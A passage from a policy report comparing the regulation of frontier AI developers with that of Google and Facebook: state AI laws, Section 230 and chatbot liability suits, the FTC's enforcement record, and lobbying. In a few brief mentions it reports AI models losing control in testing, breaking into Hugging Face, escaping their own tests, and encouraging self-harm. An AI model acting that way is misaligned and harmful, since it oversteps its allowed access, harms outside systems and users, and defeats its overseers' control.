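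| Time since reaching 100 million users | 12 years 9 months | 2 years 8 months |
| What happened next | A federal judge blocked most of it the day before it took effect | In force since January 2026 |

California's 2018 privacy act would also be a reasonable choice for the platform column, although it covers any business with revenue above $25 million. With that choice, platform regulation still took nearly twelve years, about four times as long as AI regulation. Colorado passed its AI law even sooner, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, but the law wasn't aimed at the largest companies and never took effect.

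Speed is a poor measure of strength, though. The slow Illinois case forced a company to pay $650 million, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down their practices and follow them. The table also leaves out privacy laws passed before Facebook grew large, some of which turned out to cover it.

### How much states can do

Very few states can examine a frontier model themselves. California's incident reports go to an agency whose main work is responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The Criterion AI reports that Attorney General Bonta has started building AI expertise in his office without waiting for a bill that would require it, but his lawsuit shows how much he still relies on the companies. His figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI, and he complains that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and a few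 dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute that account, but a state with fewer lawyers would probably have learned less.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and when Bonta allowed OpenAI's restructuring the next year, he announced that the company had promised to stay. A developer that left would still be subject to these laws if it served customers in the state. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a governor stands to lose jobs and tax revenue, and that risk matters more in California, home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies by the count in Regulatory Oversight's article, than in New York or Colorado.

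The effect of federal pressure is hard to separate from that of local politics. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, but she had been negotiating to weaken the bill before the order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while Biden was president, before any federal campaign against state AI laws. In each of the three states, the governor or attorney general had doubts about the legislation that were unrelated to Trump.

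One large state can partly make up for the others' weakness. California makes companies publish safety frameworks, which residents of every state can read. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggested that the California and New York laws could become a national standard in practice. ChoicePoint's second round of letters shows how one state's law can help people in states without one.

States may copy each other's weak laws as readily as strong ones. New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models when it aligned its bill with California's. Companies can also limit a state's influence by withdrawing a product there. In 2022 Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas but kept them elsewhere. An AI developer could hardly train a separate model for one state, but it could delay a release or disable a feature there.

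New York may be the first state to go beyond California's terms, because its financial regulator can add to the rules without waiting for the legislature. State politics may also be more favourable to regulation after Democrats won most of the governors' races in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a sharp rise in state AI legislation. It advises companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general, and to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell those officials.

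## Section 230 and liability for AI output

Florida and California relied mainly on general state law when they sued OpenAI in 2026, and private plaintiffs have mostly done the same. Internet platforms have defeated many such suits since the 1990s by citing Section 230. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on who the law says created a chatbot's output.

### The statute and two early cases

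Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 ruling in which a New York trial court held that an online service had made itself liable as a publisher by trying to moderate its message boards. Some critics of the law agree that the ruling punished responsible behaviour, but think paragraph (c)(2), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, would have been enough to fix the problem. Carson outlined this view in his testimony without adopting it.

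Most disputes concern paragraph (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*. Under it, courts may not treat an "interactive computer service", such as a website, as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The U.S. Code's *§230. Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The person who writes a libellous post is still liable for it.

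*Zeran v. America Online* made this protection much broader. In April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. According to EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, he called AOL repeatedly over four days while strangers phoned to abuse him. He later sued AOL for removing the advertisements too slowly.

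In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.*, the plaintiff argued that Section 230 did not protect a service that knew about a defamatory post. Older law gave him some support, since a bookshop could be liable for a libellous book if it knew what was in it. The appeals court rejected his argument in 1997, holding that telling AOL about a message did not turn it from a publisher into a distributor like a bookshop. Many other federal courts followed, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The judges feared that services facing liability for every message would severely restrict what people could post. After the ruling, a platform could leave up a post it knew was false without being liable for it.

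In 2008 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, limited Section 230's protection in a case against Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not cover those answers, because the site had helped develop them by requiring them. Section 230 did cover what users chose to write in a blank box. The test was whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Roommates.com still won in 2012, when the court decided that fair housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

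### Applying the test to a chatbot

A developer invoking Section 230(c)(1) must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. An online chatbot probably meets the first condition, and a libel suit meets the second, but the third is difficult to meet.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search about Ana Ruiz, an imaginary plumber who has never stolen anything.

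| What a web page says | What the chatbot displays | Who created the falsehood | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about theft | "Ruiz stole from a customer" | The developer's model | No protection |
| "Ruiz stole from a customer" | The same sentence, in quotation marks with a link | The page's author | Protection |
| "A customer says Ruiz stole from her" | "Ruiz stole from a customer" | The model, by turning an accusation into a fact | Probably no protection |
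| "Ruiz stole from a customer" | "One customer lost money to theft by Ruiz" | The page's author, though the model chose the words | Unclear |

In the first case, the developer might argue that the user's prompt or the training data supplied the information. Carson replies that the company chose the data, tuned the model and set the terms on which it runs. In the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer for a man suing Google anticipates the argument that a chatbot merely "remixes" existing text, and says that argument should fail if the falsehood did not already exist.

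The fourth case is much harder. The *Roommates* test favours the developer, because the page's author made the statement false. But the definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating information, which favours Ruiz. The answer matters a lot in practice, because AI search summaries mostly paraphrase other people's pages.

In February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Section 230 protects AI output during Supreme Court arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. The law's definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond those four activities and "is not protected". But he offered this as an assumption in a question about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section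 230.

### What courts have decided about AI output

The most direct ruling so far came in March 2026, when Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. Investors had sued Meta after Facebook ads drew them into a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

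The judge who ruled in *Bouck* dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had shown fraudulent ads to more people. Both cases involved Meta and the same type of fraud, so they isolate the distinction between writing and distributing content unusually well. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, says *Bouck* can mean that Section 230 has little application to new material a model produces.

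The investors lost anyway, because Seeborg ruled in June that if Meta had made the false statements, this was really a securities fraud case, and a 1998 federal law barred them from bringing it under state law. An appeals court may therefore never review his reasoning on Section 230. That August, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that courts had still not addressed how to treat AI features that transform or summarise content.

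Chatbot developers have given courts few opportunities to decide whether Section 230 protects AI output. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely linked Mark Walters, a radio host, to embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI relied on ordinary libel law instead of Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk a damaging precedent on Section 230 in a case it could win on other grounds. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors counted against a finding of negligence.

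Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google, alleging that its AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, even after he sent two written complaints to the company's legal department. In July 2026, a Delaware judge rejected all three of Google's arguments for dismissal, none of which relied on Section 230. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge stressed that Delaware requires only a possible claim at this stage. She provisionally accepted Starbuck's allegation that the AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling the AI unreliable while using its output as evidence, so he will need better evidence later.

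Starbuck's complaints to Google could matter much more than Zeran's complaints to AOL did. Proof that the responsible employees knew about specific falsehoods and did nothing would help him show actual malice, which American law requires when a public figure sues for libel. Section 230 made such knowledge irrelevant for AOL, but the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the statute does not protect Google from liability for AI-generated content.

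A lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, appears to fit the first row of the table. Google's AI Overview, a summary above its search results, falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says the sources cited in the summary did not support this, and it is seeking more than $100 million. A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

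In May 2026 a German court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). But the ruling was an interim injunction in a legal system without Section 230, so it is weak evidence of how an American court would rule.

### Suits over self-harm and violence

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. The company had not asked for dismissal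 under Section 230. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled with her in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal.

OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve in which plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

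In one of the earliest suits, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences. Defendants usually list every defence they might later need, so this doesn't show that the company expects to win on it. Other defences may matter more. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also invoked the First Amendment.

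A family suing over a death can defeat a Section 230 defence and still fail to prove that the chatbot caused it. Losing Section 230 protection therefore means only that a developer has to defend itself under the same rules as other companies.

### The social media design trials

Courts have meanwhile become less willing to let platforms rely on Section 230. In an important 2021 decision, the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap for designing a product, not for publishing anyone's post.

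In March 2026 this theory reached juries. In Los Angeles, a young woman said that features of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other people had posted. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in total. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its services. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

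The Los Angeles award was tiny for companies of that size, but thousands of similar suits are pending. Judges have also been rejecting Section 230 defences before trial. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let the state sue over Instagram's design, ruling that the claims concerned "Meta's own conduct". The article criticises the court for interpreting a 1996 statute from scratch after more than a thousand other decisions. It may also be impossible to separate design from content, since endless scrolling would be unlikely to addict anyone without content to scroll through.

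In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a Techdirt commentary page, calls this a huge change because the law's main value was ending bad suits early. A small website may be unable to afford two years of litigation, even if it would win. For Meta, the greater risk is that thousands of claims will proceed.

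All this makes it harder for AI developers to rely on Section 230. If courts hold Instagram responsible for the way it presents other people's posts, they are unlikely to excuse a company whose own model wrote the words. Lawyers suing AI developers can also reuse a theory that has already worked in front of a jury.

Companies could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection for an algorithm's output, although one might expect Section 230 to apply if the output is not the company's own speech and the First Amendment to apply if it is. A California judge ruled in August 2026 that social media feeds were not the platforms' own expression, while other courts have refused to let Section 230 cover similar features. Crowell & Moring warns that features that generate new content may get neither protection.

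### Bills to remove or grant protection

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. The bill would have removed an online service's Section 230 immunity for claims based on its use or provision of generative AI. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

Carson thinks the current text of Section 230 already excludes AI output, but he still wants Congress to say so because he fears a court will read the law too broadly, as the judges in *Zeran* did. The bill was broader than that purpose requires, since a site that used AI to translate a user's libellous post might have lost its protection even if the translation was perfect. In 2024 a federal court held that, under current law, X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts. A better bill would make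 liability depend on who created the unlawful part of the content.

In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin went further by proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings.

Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed the opposite that June. Her RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over mistakes their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Developers would have to publish documents explaining how the model works and what instructions shape its behaviour, tell professionals about its known failures, and keep this information up to date. They would get no protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct, and professionals would remain responsible for their own work.

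A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, dealt with much larger harms. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Oddly, a careless developer that met these conditions could still have been liable for one death but not for a hundred. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

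The White House's March 2026 recommendations also included a partial liability shield, covering developers when other people misuse their models, but attached no safety conditions.

### Whether Congress should grant a shield

Congress gave internet platforms a liability shield eight years before Facebook existed, but four years after ChatGPT's release it had given AI developers no comparable protection. This is evidence against the view that Washington is repeating its earlier deference. However, Congress left the question of developers' liability to judges rather than deciding to expose them to lawsuits, and passing one of the proposed shield bills would make its treatment of the two industries much more similar.

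The strongest argument for conditional protection is that it could get developers to take precautions before anyone is hurt. In a negligence suit, a company learns what it should have done only after the harm, and different juries may disagree. In 1998, Congress shielded platforms from copyright liability if they removed infringing material after a complaint and banned repeat offenders. Large platforms built systems to do both. But they also had a reason to remove lawful material whenever someone complained, so any conditions for AI developers need careful design.

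Some protection also seems fair when the user is mostly to blame. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. But negligence law can already take such safeguards into account, as it did in the case Walters lost. A liability shield would mainly make outcomes more certain and end weak cases sooner, which would help a start-up more than it would help OpenAI.

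Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that companies should be fully liable for what their AI says, because a business that would be responsible for an employee's mistake should not escape liability by replacing the employee with a chatbot. They accept that this could make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable. Their estimate that Google's AI produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. They acknowledge that most errors are harmless, but full liability would give Google a reason to fix the harmful ones.

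The RISE Act and the Illinois bill condition liability protection mostly on disclosure. A developer could keep its protection for a dangerous product if it described the product accurately and did not act recklessly. In a lawsuit, plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, which can reveal what the company knew. A shield that ended cases early would keep many of those documents private.

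A narrow version of the RISE Act is the easiest of these shields to defend, because a doctor or lawyer can check the AI's work and the client can still sue the professional. Victims of a catastrophe might have nobody to sue except the developer. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers in 1986, it created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people. The Illinois bill required developers to publish reports but did not create a comparable fund for victims.

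## The Federal Trade Commission's enforcement record

People who can't win a lawsuit against an AI developer have to rely on public authorities. For most consumer products, the main federal authority is the Federal Trade Commission. It began using its general powers against Google and Facebook in 2011, so its record allows a fairly direct comparison between the internet platform and AI periods.

### Why a first offence seldom brings a fine

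The FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so a company can break it without making a false claim. As the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

An FTC investigation usually starts in private. The agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels it to hand over documents, answer written questions and testify. If the commissioners have reason to believe the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. Many companies settle by accepting a consent order, which binds them for years without requiring them to admit liability. A company that later breaks the order owes a penalty for each violation.

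It is much harder for the FTC to get money from a company for a first violation. Unless the company has broken an existing order, a specific rule or another statute, the agency must first win an administrative case and order the company to stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022). It can then ask a court for compensation, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest. For many years the agency avoided these steps by asking federal courts for refunds along with injunctions, but the Supreme Court stopped that in 2021. A company can still agree to pay in a settlement.

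Congress can authorise fines for a first offence by passing a law on a specific subject. The 1998 children's privacy law has its own penalties, so Google had to pay $170 million in 2019 to settle claims by the FTC and New York over children's data on YouTube. Congress has passed no similar law on frontier AI. The FTC could write a rule instead, but that takes about seven years, according to *A view from DC*, a column published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

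### The privacy orders

In February 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC* (Tessler, 2011) reported that Buzz automatically created public circles of friends from the people each user emailed most, who could include doctors, employers and former spouses. Google settled with the FTC thirteen months later without paying anything. It agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme, which the FTC had never required of a company before, and to hire independent auditors for twenty years.

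Facebook's settlement followed in November 2011. Two years earlier the company had made public some information that users had kept private, such as their lists of friends. Facebook also paid nothing, but it agreed to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to have outside assessments every two years for twenty years.

Google broke its order within months. It told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their computers, then placed them anyway. The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice in February 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges*, and Google agreed that August to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for violating an order. Google's revenue that year was about $50 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly four hours of revenue.

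Facebook's penalty was much larger but took much longer. The app that supplied Cambridge Analytica collected its data in about 2014, newspapers revealed the scale of the misuse in March 2018, and the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019. The new settlement also created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it let the company keep collecting data much as before.

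The audits required by Facebook's 2011 settlement did not help much. PwC, the accounting firm that assessed the company's privacy programme, reported that the controls worked effectively between 2015 and 2017. By then Facebook knew that an app developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica. This is a discouraging precedent for the auditors that AI developers promised to hire under the September 2026 accord, who lack the binding order that backed PwC's assessments.

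### The search inquiry and the mergers

The FTC was more hesitant about competition. It began investigating Google's search business in 2011 and closed that part of the case in January 2013 without a complaint. The commissioners unanimously concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them, even if the changes hurt rivals. Google promised in a letter to let other websites keep their content out of its specialised search services, and to make it easier for advertisers to run campaigns on competing search engines. It accepted a binding order only on its use of patents.

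In March 2015 the Wall Street Journal published details of a 2012 staff memo that the FTC had released by accident. The staff had recommended suing Google for copying rivals' content, restricting advertisers, and signing exclusive contracts with websites. They had advised against suing over the most famous complaint, that Google ranked its own services first. The agency's economists were much more doubtful about a lawsuit. The memo therefore shows that the commissioners declined to bring a serious case, though their staff was divided over it.

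The FTC also let Facebook buy two young competitors. In August 2012 it closed its review of the $1 billion purchase of Instagram, and in April 2014 it allowed the $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, while telling both companies in a letter to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. In December 2020 it sued to undo both deals.

On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the case, whatever its position had been when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg found that Meta did not hold one, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with Facebook and Instagram for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

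The ruling doesn't establish that the mergers were harmless, or that the FTC could have stopped them. In 2012 the agency would have had to persuade a court that buying an app with thirteen employees and no revenue was likely to reduce competition. That question at least concerned the future of a small company, but by 2025 the market had changed so much that it no longer decided the case. This is one of the clearest examples of Collingridge's dilemma in the platform era, because the agency knew too little at the start and had lost much of its control by the time it was sure.

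### Small companies with false AI claims

The FTC's AI cases began in earnest in September 2024 with Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of the actions involved familiar "deceptive business opportunity" schemes, such as online shops that AI would supposedly run at a profit for the buyer. Another of the five companies, DoNotPay, agreed to pay $193,000 over its advertising of a "robot lawyer" that the FTC said could not do a lawyer's job.

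These cases continued under Trump. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said tests on general text had found 53 percent accuracy. In August 2026 Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over a falsely advertised AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

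The exception was Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply. It sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, dissented.

Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025, and that July the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC first acted on that instruction on 22 December 2025, when it cancelled the Rytr order, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI*. The vote was 2–0. Both commissioners were Republicans and the other three seats were empty, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*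 (2025) noted. Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in March.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* makes a respectable legal argument. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of such use. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Ferguson had written in 2024 that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. If the complaint was unsound, cancelling the order was more a correction than deference. But the FTC also argued that the order burdened a "nascent" industry. Because an order with no legal basis should be set aside whether or not it burdens innovation, this second argument suggests that policy mattered too.

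Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. That could protect chatbot developers, whose products have many lawful uses, but would not protect companies that mislead customers about their own products. The FTC promised to keep bringing cases of that kind.

### Frontier developers

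The FTC's first known investigation of a frontier developer became public in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. The agency sent OpenAI a demand of about 20 pages, which asked about a security lapse that had exposed some users' data and how the company dealt with false statements about real people. The FTC has apparently announced no complaint, settlement or closure since.

The FTC then began two studies using its authority from Congress to order companies to supply information for research, even when it doesn't suspect a violation. For one of them, in January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. In a report published a year later, FTC staff described how the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms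 could make it harder for a developer to switch partners, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The other study concerned companion chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they tested for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from conversations. The study could help the agency decide where to act, but it only required the companies to answer the questions.

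The FTC has taken only one known step towards a lawsuit over a major company's chatbot. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, its outgoing majority referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected, and no lawsuit followed.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed the policy statement that Trump had ordered in December 2025, nearly four months after his deadline. Under the proposal, an AI company might be acting deceptively if it steered its system towards an undisclosed ideological aim instead of what users asked for or reasonably expected, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Trump wanted the statement to explain how federal law displaces state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs. His main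 example, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes, was Colorado's AI law, which the state had revised by the time the proposal appeared.

The proposal is unlikely to displace much state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, so it can't override a state statute on its own. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both state and federal law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says a company could probably satisfy both by clearly disclosing that its system puts state rules ahead of users' expectations. The proposal might increase federal control over developers. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls the proposal's theory of deception "fairly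 aggressive", and the theory would let officials question how a company shapes its model's answers.

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action after reports of AI agents hacking outside systems. But the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

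On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it planned to make top executives testify, a source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The request for marketing materials suggests officials are checking the companies' promises against their conduct. A deception case might be easier than an unfairness case, because the FTC would have to prove substantial injury to consumers to show unfairness, and the Hugging Face attack hit another company. The Rytr decision would not help OpenAI much, because its agents escaped from the company's own tests and were not misused by a customer.

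Ferguson may be motivated by more than safety. Walker reports that he said in September that AI firms were frightening the public to get rules that would serve as a "moat" against smaller rivals. He also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An official with these suspicions can still enforce existing law strictly, but he is unlikely to ask Congress for more laws.

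### The two records compared

Almost all of the FTC's completed AI cases involve companies other than frontier developers, so counting all its AI cases together would overstate how tough it has been on those developers.

| | Google and Facebook, 2011–2019 | Other sellers of AI products, 2024–2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of action | Two privacy settlements, three penalties, one search inquiry and two merger reviews | At least ten cases, mostly over false advertising | Two investigations and two studies, but no complaint |
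| Size of target | Among the world's most valuable companies by 2019 | Mostly small or medium-sized | The two most valuable AI start-ups |
| Time from conduct to action | Thirteen months for Buzz, two years for Facebook's privacy changes, about five for Cambridge Analytica | About three years for DoNotPay | Less than three months from the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to the 2026 demands |
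| Remedy | Twenty years of audits, and penalties of $22.5 million, $170 million and $5 billion | Bans on false claims, and some payments, such as DoNotPay's $193,000 | None so far |

The times in the table measure different things. The FTC reached a settlement over Buzz thirteen months after the product launched, whereas the 2026 demands are an early step in an investigation that could last years. The 2023 investigation of OpenAI also started quickly.

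Still, the FTC isn't clearly slower with AI than it was with platforms. Facebook had been open to the public for five years and two months when it settled with the FTC in 2011, and ChatGPT won't reach that age until early 2028. If the current investigation produces an order by then, the FTC will have matched its pace with Facebook. Eight states have already gone further, with their attorneys general filing coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

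### Did the agency lack law, staff or will?

Defenders of the FTC argue that it did what a small agency with an old statute could do. They are largely right about fines, since the FTC had no power to fine Google or Facebook for the conduct behind the 2011 settlements. Congress had also made the agency cautious. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children in 1978, the Washington Post accused it of becoming a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

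The FTC was also short of staff. In 2019 it told Congress that it had about 40 people working full-time on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection regulator had around 500 employees. Investigating an AI model may require scarcer and more expensive skills than reading a privacy policy. But in 2025 Ferguson planned to shrink the agency to about 1,100 people, so the present shortage is partly the administration's choice.

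Neither explanation accounts for the decisions on competition. In the search inquiry, the FTC already had a statute, a long investigation and a staff recommendation to sue. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020 under an antitrust law from 1890, and won in 2024. Its victory shows that a new statute wasn't necessary, though it doesn't prove that the FTC would have won in 2013, because the facts had changed since then and the Justice Department focused on contracts that made Google the default search engine.

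The FTC's behaviour since 2023 also suggests that enforcement depends more on willingness to act than on new legal powers. Congress gave the agency no new power over frontier AI before the October 2026 demands, and the agency had already used the same investigative power on OpenAI in 2023. Curi describes the new demands as one of several steps the administration has taken to appear firm after the hacking incidents. If so, the investigation could weaken when the White House loses interest, particularly now that the Commission has no Democratic members to object.

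The FTC's inability to fine first offenders will matter more if the investigation succeeds. Google's 2011 order lasts until 2031 and Meta's current one until 2040, so the FTC could seek penalties quickly if either company violated its order's privacy terms with an AI product. OpenAI and Anthropic are under no such order, so a first case against either over the same conduct would probably end in an order and years of audits, with fines only if the company then violated the order.

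## Lobbying, election spending and officials from industry

Companies try to influence whether officials enforce the rules by hiring lobbyists, paying for election advertising and exchanging staff with the government. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when money, staff exchanges or a shared outlook leads a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Capture is hard to prove, even though meetings and payments leave records, because an official who agrees with a company may have agreed with it all along.

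### Google and Facebook come to Washington

Companies must report how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise, though not what they ask for. Google opened a Washington office in 2005. Its lobbying spending rose from less than $1 million in 2006 to about $2.8 million in 2008. Facebook arrived in 2009, according to the Benton Institute's *These tech companies are spending millions on high-priced lobbyists*. Most of the figures for the next few years come from MapLight's *Facebook Lobbying Expenditures Surpass Google for First Time in Decade*, Adweek's *Does Facebook Need To Spend More On Lobbying?* and Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook Lobbying Spend Up 196%, Google Up 70% In 2012*.

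| Year | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $4.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 2010 | $5.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 2011 | $9.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 2012 | $16.5 million | $4.0 million |
| 2013 | $15.8 million | $6.4 million |
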